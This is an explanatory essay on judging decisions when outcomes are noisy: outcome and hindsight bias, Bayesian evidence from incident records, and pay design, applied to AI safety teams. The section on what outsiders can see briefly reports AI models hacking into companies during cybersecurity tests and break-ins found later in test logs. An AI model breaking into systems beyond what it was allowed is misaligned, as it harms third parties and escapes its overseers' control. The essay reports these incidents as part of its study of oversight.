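# Rewarding decisions or results when outcomes are noisy, and what this means for judging AI safety teams

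## Decisions, results and luck

An organisation can judge its decision-makers by their results alone (outcome accountability) or by how they reached their decisions, whatever happened afterwards (process accountability). The choice matters little when good decisions reliably lead to good results, but it matters a great deal when luck also affects the results, as in medicine, investment, intelligence analysis and deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe to release.

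Decision analysts, economists and psychologists have all worked on the question, and they use different words for overlapping ideas, so the terms come first.

### Good decisions and good results

A result is what happened after a decision, including the part due to chance. Decision quality is how good the choice was, given the information that its maker had at the time or should have gathered. Kelman (2022), in *Good decision, bad outcome*, explains the difference through the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser's maxim that good decisions sometimes have poor outcomes. If the forecast gives a 95% chance of rain, carrying an umbrella is a good decision, even if no rain falls and the umbrella is a nuisance. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives unhurt made a bad decision and was lucky. Zeckhauser's own case is closer to the decisions that organisations face. He and his wife bought an apartment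 beside his workplace because apartments there seldom came up for sale. Soon afterwards the pandemic hit and prices collapsed. They would have got a much better deal by waiting, but they had no reason to wait, given what they knew when they bought.

A decision can be good or bad, and so can its result, which gives four combinations. Mark Otto, a retired government statistician, names them in Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), borrowing partly from poker. A good decision that ends well is a "deserved win", and one that ends badly is a "bad beat". A bad decision that ends well is "dumb luck", and one that ends badly is "just deserts". Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because people are rewarded before anyone notices that their reasoning was poor, and they then repeat it. Poker players call the habit of judging a decision by its result "resulting". Psychologists call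 it outcome bias when people rate the same decision, made on the same information, as worse because it turned out badly.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who held that every real decision is "a bet" and should be judged on the stakes and the odds. They add that information which arrives after the choice has no bearing on how good the choice was, since the decision-maker could not have used it. But they allow that an outsider who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a bad result as some evidence that the decision was bad. Most principals are outsiders in this sense, so they have reason to take results into account.

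Judging a decision separately from its result requires some other standard. In *Decisions are more important than results*, De Reyck and Degraeve (2010) start by asking what the decision-makers are trying to achieve, what they can feasibly do, and which consequences they have to watch for. Decision-makers choose well when they assess the available options against those aims using the best information they have. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, describes a good decision as one that fits the facts and the organisation's values, leaves room to change course, and is practical, which includes being acceptable to political leaders, employees and the public. Being acceptable to everyone makes a choice easier to carry out, but does not in itself make it a better bet. People who fear blame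 may make a defensive decision, choosing the option that is easiest to justify over the one they believe is best for the organisation.

### Noise

Noise is variation in results that the decision-maker neither controlled nor could foresee. Ariely (2010), in *Good Decisions. Bad Outcomes*, describes someone who practises kicking a football with closed eyes. After a few tries, the kicker can predict quite well where the ball will land. Then a dog runs off with it. Nobody would replace the kicker with someone better at predicting the dog, but Ariely thinks boards do this to managers. In his business example, a manager opens a chain of seafood restaurants on the Gulf Coast before the BP oil spill. When the restaurants fail, the board cuts the competent manager's pay and perhaps fires them.

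Ariely also asked board members how much more a company's stock would be worth under a good chief executive than under a mediocre one, and their average answer was about 10%. The poll was informal and didn't measure what executives contribute, but it suggests that the people who set executives' pay already believe that much of what moves a share price is beyond any executive's control.

The word "foresee" in the definition matters because a restaurant owner who ignored a storm warning cannot call the storm noise. Similarly, if a reviewer of AI models skipped an easy and obvious test, a fault that the test would have caught was not bad luck. After something goes wrong, the two sides often disagree about whether the cause was bad luck or carelessness.

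### Who answers to whom, and for what

Economists call the party that sets the rewards the principal and the party whose choices earn them the agent. The standard case is an employer and an employee. Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016), in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016*, explain that setting rewards is difficult only when the two parties' interests differ and the employer cannot observe everything the employee does. An employee who always acted in both parties' interest could draw a fixed salary, and an employer who saw every action could pay for the actions themselves. Otherwise, the employer has to rely on an imperfect measure of performance, such as a firm's share price. The share price moves with the whole economy as well as with the manager's work, so a board that pays by share price alone rewards managers for good luck and punishes them for bad luck.

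In an AI company, the same person is often both agent and principal. A reviewer answers to a head of safety, who answers to a chief executive, who answers to a board. A dangerous model might also harm people outside the company, who usually have no say in how anyone there is paid.

A definition published by the National Academies describes accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Process and outcome accountability differ in what people must answer for. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes a pure form of each. Under pure process accountability, evaluators look at how people did the task and give minimal weight to the results. Under pure outcome accountability, they do the reverse. Most real systems combine the two but favor one, and the balance depends on the task.

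Supporters of process accountability argue that rewarding results is unfair and inefficient because people control their methods but not their luck. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people under pressure to deliver sometimes find ways to control what everyone had put down to chance, while people who answer only for procedure can excuse a failure by saying they followed best practice. Patil and colleagues also observe that partisans in these debates tend to want strict outcome accountability for groups they distrust and more lenient process accountability for groups they trust, so a preference for one system may owe as much to politics as to evidence.

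Both arguments apply to safety work. An incident that looks like bad luck may be one a more inventive test would have caught. Process accountability also does not automatically reward good decisions, because a reviewer can complete every item on a checklist and still draw the wrong conclusion from the answers. Assessing the reviewer's judgement is a separate task, and it is harder than confirming that the checklist was completed.

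### Release now or delay

Suppose a reviewer at an AI developer can release a model now or delay it for more tests. A serious incident would cause a loss of 100 units, counting harm to people outside the company as well as to the company itself. The delay causes a loss of 3 units, whatever the tests find. After the delay and the fixes that come with it, the chance of an incident is 1%. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

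The expected loss from an option is its average loss over many repetitions of the same choice. Delay loses 3 units for certain and has a 1% chance of losing another 100, so its expected loss is 4 units. The expected loss from release depends on how risky the model is today.

| Chance of an incident on release now | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of delay | Right choice | Releases that end without an incident |
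|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 4 | Release | 98 in 100 |
| 6% | 6 | 4 | Delay | 94 in 100 |

In general, releasing now is right when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is less than *D*, where *p* is the chance of an incident on release now, *q* is the chance after delay, *L* is the loss from an incident and *D* is the cost of delay. The product (*p* − *q*) × *L* is the harm that the extra tests would prevent on average. With the numbers above, the two options are equally good when *p* is 4%.

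If the risk of an incident is 2%, the reviewer should release the model. That remains the right decision even in the 2 cases out of 100 where an incident follows, which are bad beats. If the risk is 6%, the reviewer should delay. Releasing is then a bad decision, but it ends well 94 times in 100 through dumb luck. Delaying the 2% model is also a mistake, but no incident follows in 99 cases out of 100, so the delay looks prudent. Each mistake loses 2 units more on average than the better choice, so a principal who cared only about the average result would want to discourage both equally.

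Whether the reviewer in the example decided well depends on whose losses are counted, so somebody has to settle that before a principal can judge the reviewer. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 units fall on the developer and outsiders bear the rest. The developer's own expected loss is then 1.2 units if it releases the 6% model and 3.2 if it delays, so a company that ignored outsiders would want the release. It might then praise the reviewer for a decision that was bad for everyone taken together.

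The sum also assumes that the organisation can survive its losses. Averages are a sensible guide for someone who will face many similar choices and survive the bad outcomes. De Reyck and Degraeve, who argue strongly for rewarding decisions over results, concede that a company which always decides well but too often gets bad results will go bankrupt, and they recommend spreading risk over many projects. A company cannot spread risk this way if a single incident could end it or do irreparable harm. One answer is to keep the method but count ruin as far worse than its cost in money. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents as the orthodox account, allows this because it tells people to prefer the option with the greatest expected value by their own lights. In the example, once the loss from an incident exceeds 300 units, delay becomes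 the right choice even at 2%. The example does not settle whether any finite number suits the worst cases.

### What a safety team does, and what others can see of it

The reviewer in the example belongs to a safety team, the staff of an AI developer who test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards, monitor use and advise on release. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists such duties for the company's own models, including writing usage policies, influencing training, testing for harmful outputs, enforcing the policies in real time and spotting new kinds of misuse.

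Advice on whether to release a model usually depends on test results. Developers specify in advance certain capabilities that would be too dangerous without stronger protection, such as the ability to help people with only basic technical training build biological or nuclear weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that most of the companies' policies call for comparing test results with thresholds of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these assessments inform the decisions that follow. When a result is ambiguous, someone still has to weigh it against the drawbacks of delaying release.

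Some of this work produces results that an outsider can count. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who trace misuse, ban the accounts involved and publish regular reports. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security flaws that it found in its own systems. That count is impressive but hard to interpret, because a large number of fixes could result from a diligent search or from a system that had many flaws to begin with. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the scale was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry.

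Delays are visible too, and so is much of what a company loses by them. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In late November Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and he called six weeks substantial in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as writing of "costly delays" from setbacks in launching models. The benefit of a delay,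 if there is one, is an incident that does not happen, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but that is no evidence about whether the model needed the extra work.

Incidents are the clearest result of all when they come to light, but that can take months. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity skills. Anthropic learned of three break-ins by its own models only when staff went back over 141,000 test runs. A manager who gave out bonuses in June for a spring with no reported incidents could have been rewarding an incomplete record.

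The principal wants good decisions, because people who keep deciding well get better results over many decisions. But decision quality is hard to observe, while results are noisy but easy to observe, at least when they surface. To judge a decision, the principal has to find out what the reviewer knew, which tests the reviewer ran or left out, and what odds the evidence supported. The reviewer is best placed to answer but has an interest in the verdict. Ariely, who wants companies to reward decisions, grants that outcomes are easier to measure. In the example, a reviewer who rightly releases the 2% model and one who wrongly releases the 6% model will nearly always both report that nothing happened.

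## How much a result reveals, and how much people read into it

A principal who sees only results has to infer from them how well people decided, and Bayes' rule gives an exact way to do this. When incidents are rare, a year without one is almost no evidence of good work. An incident is much stronger evidence of bad work, but it still leaves considerable doubt.

### What a clean year is worth

Suppose a sound safety team has a 2% chance of a serious incident in any year, and a weak team has a 6% chance. An observer doesn't know which kind of team a company has and starts by thinking the two equally likely. These numbers are invented, like those in the release example, and a threefold difference in risk is large.

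The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the result if the team is sound, divided by the probability of the same result if the team is weak. A clean year has a probability of 98% with a sound team and 94% with a weak one, so its likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04. The likelihood ratio of an incident is 0.02/0.06, or one third. To update a belief, the observer multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

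odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The observer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the team is sound. One clean year raises the odds to 1.04 to 1, a probability of 51%. One incident lowers them to 1 to 3, or 25%. If the years are independent, their ratios multiply.

| Record | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the team is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One clean year | 1.04 | 51% |
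| Ten clean years | 1.52 | 60% |
| 53 clean years | 9.1 | 90% |
| One year, with an incident | 0.33 | 25% |
| Ten years, one of them with an incident | 0.49 | 33% |

The observer needs about 53 years without an incident to become 90% confident that the team is sound. Only about a third of sound teams would go that long without one, so most could not prove themselves this way. A team that has one incident needs about 26 clean years to return to 50:50 odds of being sound.

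An incident therefore deserves attention, but a company that dismissed every team that had one would make many mistakes. If half of all teams are sound, one in four of the dismissed teams would be sound. In any one year, the policy would also leave 94% of the weak teams in place.

The verdict also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who had good reasons to be 90% confident that a team was sound should still be 75% confident after an incident.

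A record with no failures still puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* trials with no failures, a rate of up to about 3/*n* is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 50 years without a failure, the yearly rate could still be as high as 6%, which is the weak team's rate. It would take 150 years without a failure to bring the limit down to 2%.

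Tests provide more trials than years do, and a thousand test runs without a failure bring the limit down to 0.3%, though even that can be too high to reassure anyone. Anthropic's staff found the three break-ins mentioned in the previous section when they went back over 141,000 test runs. If each break-in had taken place in a single run, a spot check of 1,000 random runs would have missed all three about 98 times in 100. After a clean check, the rule of three would still have allowed for more than 400 break-ins in the full set. The limit also holds only for conditions like those in the test, and the public may use a model in ways that no tester tried.

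### Why real records are weaker evidence

The calculation assumes that a team's risk stays the same for decades, that nobody else affects the number of incidents, and that the team notices every incident it has, none of which is true of an AI developer.

Developers keep replacing their models, and a year without incidents on an old model is evidence about the team only to the extent that the same methods work on the new one. More capable models may also make the task harder, so a team whose risk rises from 2% to 6% for that reason may be working as well as before. If a company gives its most dangerous models to its best reviewers, those reviewers could have as many incidents as weaker colleagues who handle less dangerous ones.

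Responsibility for an incident is usually shared. Suppose that each year there is also a 10% chance of an incident from causes outside the safety team's control, such as a mistake by another department. The yearly chance of an incident is then 11.8% with a sound team and 15.4% with a weak one. An incident lowers the observer's belief that the team is sound only from 50% to 43%, because the incident probably had nothing to do with the team. An investigation that establishes the cause can restore the lost information, which is a good reason to investigate before assigning blame.

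A weak team's record can look as good as a sound team's if the weak team notices fewer of its incidents. Suppose the sound team has an incident in 2% of years and notices 90% of them, while the weak team has one in 6% of years and notices 30%. Both teams then record an incident in 1.8% of years, although the weak team lets through three times as many. If the weak team noticed fewer than 30%, its record would look better than the sound team's.

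Successful prevention is also hard to credit, because nobody can point to the harm it avoided. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman made this the title of their 2001 article on process improvement in companies, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*. Time spent on prevention reduces output immediately, while the benefit comes later. It is much easier to thank someone who repairs a failure that everyone saw. In a safety team, the person who handles an incident well could get more credit than a colleague whose extra test prevented one.

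Industrial safety has the same problem, even though it has far more data. Many companies track the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. If a firm with 100 employees averages one injury a year, a manager's bonus based on this number would depend mostly on chance. The firm would record no injuries in 37% of years and two or more in 26%, even if nobody worked any more or less safely.

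One way to tell whether results in a field mostly reflect skill is to compare their actual spread with the spread that pure chance would produce, as if coin tosses decided every football match. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) describes how Michael Mauboussin used this comparison to rank sports, investments and gambling, with chess at the skill end and roulette at the luck end. Sornette and colleagues think that rewarding success is adequate near the chess end, where success and merit go together. They warn that where luck dominates, a society that rewards success and limits the consequences of failure encourages people to gamble.

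Serious AI incidents may be too rare for even this comparison to work. Twenty developers with sound teams would together have no incident in about 67 years out of 100, and twenty with weak teams would still have none in 29. A year without incidents across the industry would be better evidence than one at a single company, but it would not settle whether the teams are sound.

### The same decision with two endings

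Psychologists have measured how much a result actually changes people's minds, as distinct from how much it should. The clearest experiments give people everything the decision-maker knew, so they can learn nothing more about the decision from the result.

In the first of five experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

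The gap was larger for a choice further removed from the result. A physician chose between two diagnostic tests that were equally good on the figures given, then operated on the disease the chosen test indicated. In one version, students rated the choice of test −0.07 when the operation succeeded and −1.30 when it failed.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their study whether results should affect the rating. Seven said no and one was unsure, but all seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet all four had rated the successes higher.

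Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew more than they were told. To address this, the third experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can know more than the odds. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, the gamble's result still affected their ratings, which were 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a reviewer who delays a model might be judged more harshly if a rival releases a comparable one and nothing goes wrong.

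In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants that the physician knew no more than the participants did and would not carry out the operation. They also excluded ratings from anyone who thought results should count. The bias shrank to about 3 points on the 60-point scale, but it also affected predictions of how competent the physician would be in future.

The last experiment is the most interesting for anyone choosing whom to trust. Each of 111 students in a class on decision-making imagined another student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card won them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck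 is poor, but less sense after a red card, which is a reason to stay. So a student who switched after losing had decided better than one who switched after winning. Yet when the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Most of the others did not change their minds.

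The experiment had only twenty students, and each saw both versions of the same case, so many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Two much larger studies gave each participant only one version. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. Half judged the physician's decision, and half judged the same decision made by the patient. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) included the physician's case in a survey of 2,058 Americans.

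| Ratings of the physician's decision to operate (−3 to 3) | Participants | After success | After failure | Stated risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 20 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 8% in both versions |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 8% in both versions |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 8% if it succeeded, 2% if it failed |

The last row compares operations with different risks. Toubia and colleagues described a safer operation in the version where the patient died, so the decision to go ahead was a better one, but people still rated it lower. The bias would probably have looked larger if the risks had been equal. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

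Aiyer and colleagues also found that outcomes affected people's judgments more when the decision was made for somebody else. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 1.36 points for physicians and 0.86 for patients, although the operation and the odds were the same. A safety reviewer's position is closer to the physician's, since other people bear most of the harm from a bad release.

Most participants in the replication said that one should take the outcome into account, and their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 clearly thought that one should not, and even they rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). A principal who wants to correct the bias may therefore have to deal with some evaluators who judge by results without meaning to and many others who think it is right to do so.

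Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither they nor Baron and Hershey included a version with no ending, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. They also tested only one medical story. They mention research in which the bias weakened when evaluators had to consider the decision-maker's intentions before rating, and other work suggesting that it is weaker in senior people. An organisation may therefore be able to reduce the bias, but a simple warning is unlikely to be enough, since Baron and Hershey concluded that understanding the bias does not eliminate it.

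### Hindsight

People in the outcome bias experiments know the odds, but in a real inquiry the odds are usually in dispute, and knowing the result distorts people's estimates of them. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this distortion in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe his experiments, people read about a situation and estimated the probability of each possible ending. Fischhoff told some of them the ending and asked what probability people who did not know it would give. Their estimates for that ending were higher than those of people who really did not know. Knowing the ending also changed which facts they considered relevant.

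This is hindsight bias. It changes people's estimate of how likely the result was (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*), whereas outcome bias changes their opinion of the decision. The two can occur together. In the release example, the reviewer should release a model if its risk of an incident is below 4%. Suppose the reviewer correctly put the risk at 2% and released the model, and an incident occurred. If the board now feels that the risk must have been 5%, it will conclude that the reviewer should have delayed. The board has applied the correct rule to a mistaken estimate, and the mistake will be hard to show unless someone wrote down the reviewer's estimate beforehand.

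### Coaches, footballers and near misses

Unlike laboratory participants, who lose nothing by rating carelessly, professional coaches have strong reasons to judge well. They also see plenty of results, yet they still seem to overreact to them. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) studied basketball coaches and, according to Aiyer and colleagues, found that they were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. A team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as a team that wins by one point, so a good reason to change strategy after the loss would normally also be a good reason after the win.

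Outcome bias also affects how people rate footballers, according to research that Yang and colleagues cite. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which the results of a financial agent's risky investments affected how much people trusted the agent, even though those results were random.

These findings are about people whose results arrive every week. A safety team's serious incidents might be years apart, so a principal who misreads one has few chances to discover the mistake.

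A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are especially easy to misread because they combine a good result with evidence of a bad decision. Suppose the manager of an unmanned space mission makes a risky decision, and the mission avoids failure only by luck. The luck does not change the quality of the decision, but an evaluator who looks only at the result will count the mission as a success and may conclude that the risk was smaller than it seemed.

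Yang and colleagues found that outcomes also affect how people judge machines. Seventy-five participants looked at 150 pictures and then tried to recognise some of them in 40 trials. In each trial they chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated how much they trusted the aid. After a wrong recommendation, trust fell more when the participant's final answer was also wrong than when the participant ignored the advice and got the answer right, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake. A company might naturally react in the same way, losing less trust in a weak safeguard that fails if somebody happens to catch the problem.

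An observer who ignores near misses discards the best evidence available. Suppose that near misses are ten times as common as incidents, so that a sound team has a 20% chance of a near miss in any year and a weak team has a 60% chance. A near miss then has a likelihood ratio of one third, the same as an incident. It should lower the observer's belief that the team is sound from 50% to 25%, even though no harm followed. A year without a near miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, and raises that belief from 50% to 67%. Four such years in a row raise it past 90%, while an observer who counts only incidents would need 53 years without one.

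The calculation assumes that the observer hears about every near miss, which depends on staff reporting them. If staff expect to be punished for reporting, the sound team may again have the worse record.

### Lessons that language models draw from luck

Developers now build AI agents that write notes on their past work and read them before starting again. Through these notes, luck in past results can also affect later work. Nakayashiki tested how much this matters in *Lessons from Luck*, a single-author preprint from October 2026.

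The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices or exporting data. Each task had two tools. In a log of past runs, the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had picked the better tool and either succeeded or failed because of a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of a published memory system called ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson, the full log and the result of the previous run, and chose a tool for the next run. The log was long enough that the better tool still had the higher success rate after any single failure.

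Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when it had a lesson written after a chance failure, compared with 0.4% when it had either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success. All of these sessions had the same log and the same information about the failure, so the lesson written after the failure led some of them to choose against the evidence they had.

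The effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and about 18 points in the other half. Without that statement, a recent failure might have been a sign that the tool had developed a fault, so trying the other one was not clearly a mistake.

The models also differed a great deal. Nakayashiki classed six of the 11 as letting chance results affect their next decision, and Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after a chance failure. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it in the comparisons used for this result. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly noted that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong".

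Lucky successes did much less harm than unlucky failures. When the previous run had used the worse tool and succeeded, the lesson made almost no difference, and the new session nearly always went back to the better tool. This differs from the view of Mark Otto, the statistician quoted in the previous section, who thought that dumb luck does the most damage because people repeat what worked. However, the log in this experiment made it unusually easy to see that the lucky choice had been poor.

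Nakayashiki tried two remedies. The first added three sentences to the writing instructions, asking the model to judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known before the outcome. This reduced the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second gave the model the same instructions after successes as after failures and allowed it to write that nothing needed to change, which reduced the rate to 3.1%. Neither worked for every model. With Mistral Large 4, the rate went from 16.9% to 18.4% with the first remedy and to 15.2% with the second. The second remedy suggests also checking, in human reviews, whether the people who write up an incident are free to conclude that nothing should change.

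The study covers one lesson, read once, in artificial tasks with two options. It measured which tool the models chose, not how they rated anyone's decision, so it did not test outcome bias directly. Toubia and colleagues came closer by giving a language model each participant's other survey answers and asking it to respond as that person would. These simulated participants approved of the physician's decision whether the patient lived or died, which may reflect trust in doctors rather than good judgement. When offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk, they refused it only 4% of the time, while about 45% of the real people refused it. Anyone who wants to use a model as an impartial judge of decisions would have to test it on the kind of case it will judge.

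### When a result is fair evidence

It can still be rational to look at results. In the subtitle of *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) ask when such judgement is justified. As the previous section noted, they had allowed in their earlier paper, which named the bias, that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew.

A judge who does not know the odds a decision-maker faced may reasonably suppose that the result that happened was more likely than one that did not. If the judge knows only that something terrible happened, such as a space-shuttle accident, it is sensible to start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. Results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

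Baron and Hershey give two more reasons for taking results seriously. First, a result can improve the next decision, even if it doesn't show how good the last one was. For example, someone who draws from a deck of unknown composition learns a little from each card. Second, when deciding on punishment, it is usually difficult to establish what somebody knew, so the severity of the harm can serve as a clue to how negligent they were. Punishing worse consequences more heavily may also set clearer precedents, even when the evaluator does know what the person knew.

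This reply is strong for AI developers, whose boards usually know much less about a model than the reviewers do. A board that hears only that an incident has occurred is right to think less of the team. But the likelihood ratio limits how much less. In the example, it justifies lowering the board's estimate of the team from 50% to 25%, which is far from treating the incident as proof. The same reasoning doesn't justify rewarding a team for a quiet year, since that raises the estimate by only one percentage point.

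The reply might also excuse the people in the experiments, who may not have believed that they knew everything the physician knew. Baron and Hershey accept this possibility, but they still call the resulting judgement biased if the person judging has no good reason for the disbelief. Disbelief also poorly explains the ratings of bets on a roulette wheel, where private knowledge could not have helped.

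The case for judging a decision by its result weakens as the judge learns more about how the decision was made. Once a board has seen which tests the reviewers ran, what odds they gave and why they recommended release, an incident matters mainly for any new facts it reveals.

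## What pay should depend on when results are noisy

A noisy result is weak evidence of how well someone worked, but economists usually advise giving it a little weight in pay rather than none. The right weight depends on how noisy the result is and on what else the employer can observe. It also depends on the rest of the job, because a bonus for one task can draw people away from another. This advice comes from models that fit sales or factory work better than the prevention of rare disasters.

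### Pay as a response to evidence

A fixed salary gives an employee no financial reason to work harder. Pay that depends on results does, but it also exposes the employee to luck. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would take a certain $50,000 over an even chance of $20,000 or $80,000. An employer who offers risky pay must therefore pay more on average, or the employee will go elsewhere. The employer should add risk only when the extra effort it encourages is worth the extra pay.

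Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, explains the simplest version of this trade-off. An employee chooses high or low effort, and the employer sees only the result, *x*. The cheapest pay scheme that still produces high effort, *s*(*x*), satisfies

1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ × [1 − *f*L(*x*)/*f*H(*x*)]

Here *f*H(*x*) and *f*L(*x*) are the probabilities of the result *x* under high and low effort, and *u*′ is how much the employee values one more dollar. People value an extra dollar less as their pay rises, so a higher left-hand side means higher pay. The constants λ and μ are just large enough to make the employee accept the job and prefer high effort. Pay therefore varies only with the likelihood ratio, the measure of evidence from the previous section.

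Suppose that high effort makes a team sound and low effort makes it weak, with yearly incident risks of 2% and 6% as before. The term in square brackets is about 0.04 after a clean year and −2 after an incident. Under a common assumption about risk aversion (logarithmic utility), the left-hand side equals pay, so the penalty for an incident is 49 times the bonus for a clean year.

The employer in this model learns nothing from the result, because it designed the pay so that the employee would work hard and knows that the employee did. Anyone who loses pay after an incident was careful but unlucky. The penalty exists because without it nobody would have had a financial reason to be careful. So a company could penalise a bad result without showing outcome bias, which would mean thinking less of the person's decision because of the result. The model does not cover whether staff would accept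 this as fair.

### Which measures to use

Employers usually have information besides the result, such as a supervisor's impressions or a rival's performance. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that an additional measure can improve a pay scheme if and only if it carries information about the employee's action that the existing measures lack. Economists call this the informativeness principle. It applies no matter how noisy the new measure is, provided the measure costs nothing to collect and use.

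Even a very noisy measure can be worth including in pay if the employer gives it a small enough weight. Halving the weight halves the incentive but cuts the cost of the added risk to about a quarter, so there is always some weight at which the incentive is worth more than the added risk costs.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. The machine can also break down because of a part he doesn't look after. If nobody can tell which part failed, his pay has to depend on running time alone. If the employer can find out, the repairman should earn more when the failed part was outside his control. Similarly, a company that traces an incident to another department's mistake should not penalise the safety team as if its tests had failed.

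The principle also implies that pay should ignore some information. Suppose that locking the door makes a burglary less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes. An insurer should then charge the customer a fixed amount for any burglary and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss gives no further evidence of whether the customer locked the door. Baron and Hershey suggested that the severity of harm can be a clue to negligence, but this is true only where carelessness makes incidents worse as well as more frequent. If poor testing affects only whether an incident happens, a reviewer's penalty shouldn't grow with the damage.

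An employer who can observe an employee's actions should base pay on them and ignore the result. Leaver (2022), in *Incentives and Performance*, applies this principle to rewarding public officials in Rwanda. An official who works with Turkish producers may contribute to export growth, but global demand also affects it. If the ministry can observe how well the official did this work, it should base the reward on that. Otherwise it should use the most closely related activities it can observe, such as a trade fair, and add another measure only if it is informative.

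Collecting information costs money, so an employer may want to do it only some of the time. Holmström's 1979 paper points out that an investigation is still useful if the employer orders one only after a sufficiently bad result, or only at random. Random checks work especially well when they reveal precisely what the employee did. For safety teams, they can also find poor work that has not yet led to an incident.

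### How much weight a noisy result should get

In a simple model, the result equals effort, *e*, plus noise with variance *v*. Pay is *a* + *b* × result, where *a* is a fixed salary and *b* is the share of the result that the employee receives. Effort is as bad for the employee as losing *ce*²/2 in pay, so each additional unit is harder than the last. The employee's dislike of risk is *r*.

Risky pay is worth less to the employee than the same average pay with no risk. Under the model's assumptions, the difference is *rb*²*v*/2. After subtracting the cost of effort as well, the employee gets

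*a* + *be* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²*v*/2

The employee chooses the effort that maximises this amount. One more unit of effort earns *b* and costs *ce*, so the best choice is *e* = *b*/*c*. The employer keeps the rest of the result, which averages (1 − *b*)*e* − *a*. Adding the two amounts and substituting *b*/*c* for *e* gives their total gain:

*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²*v*/2

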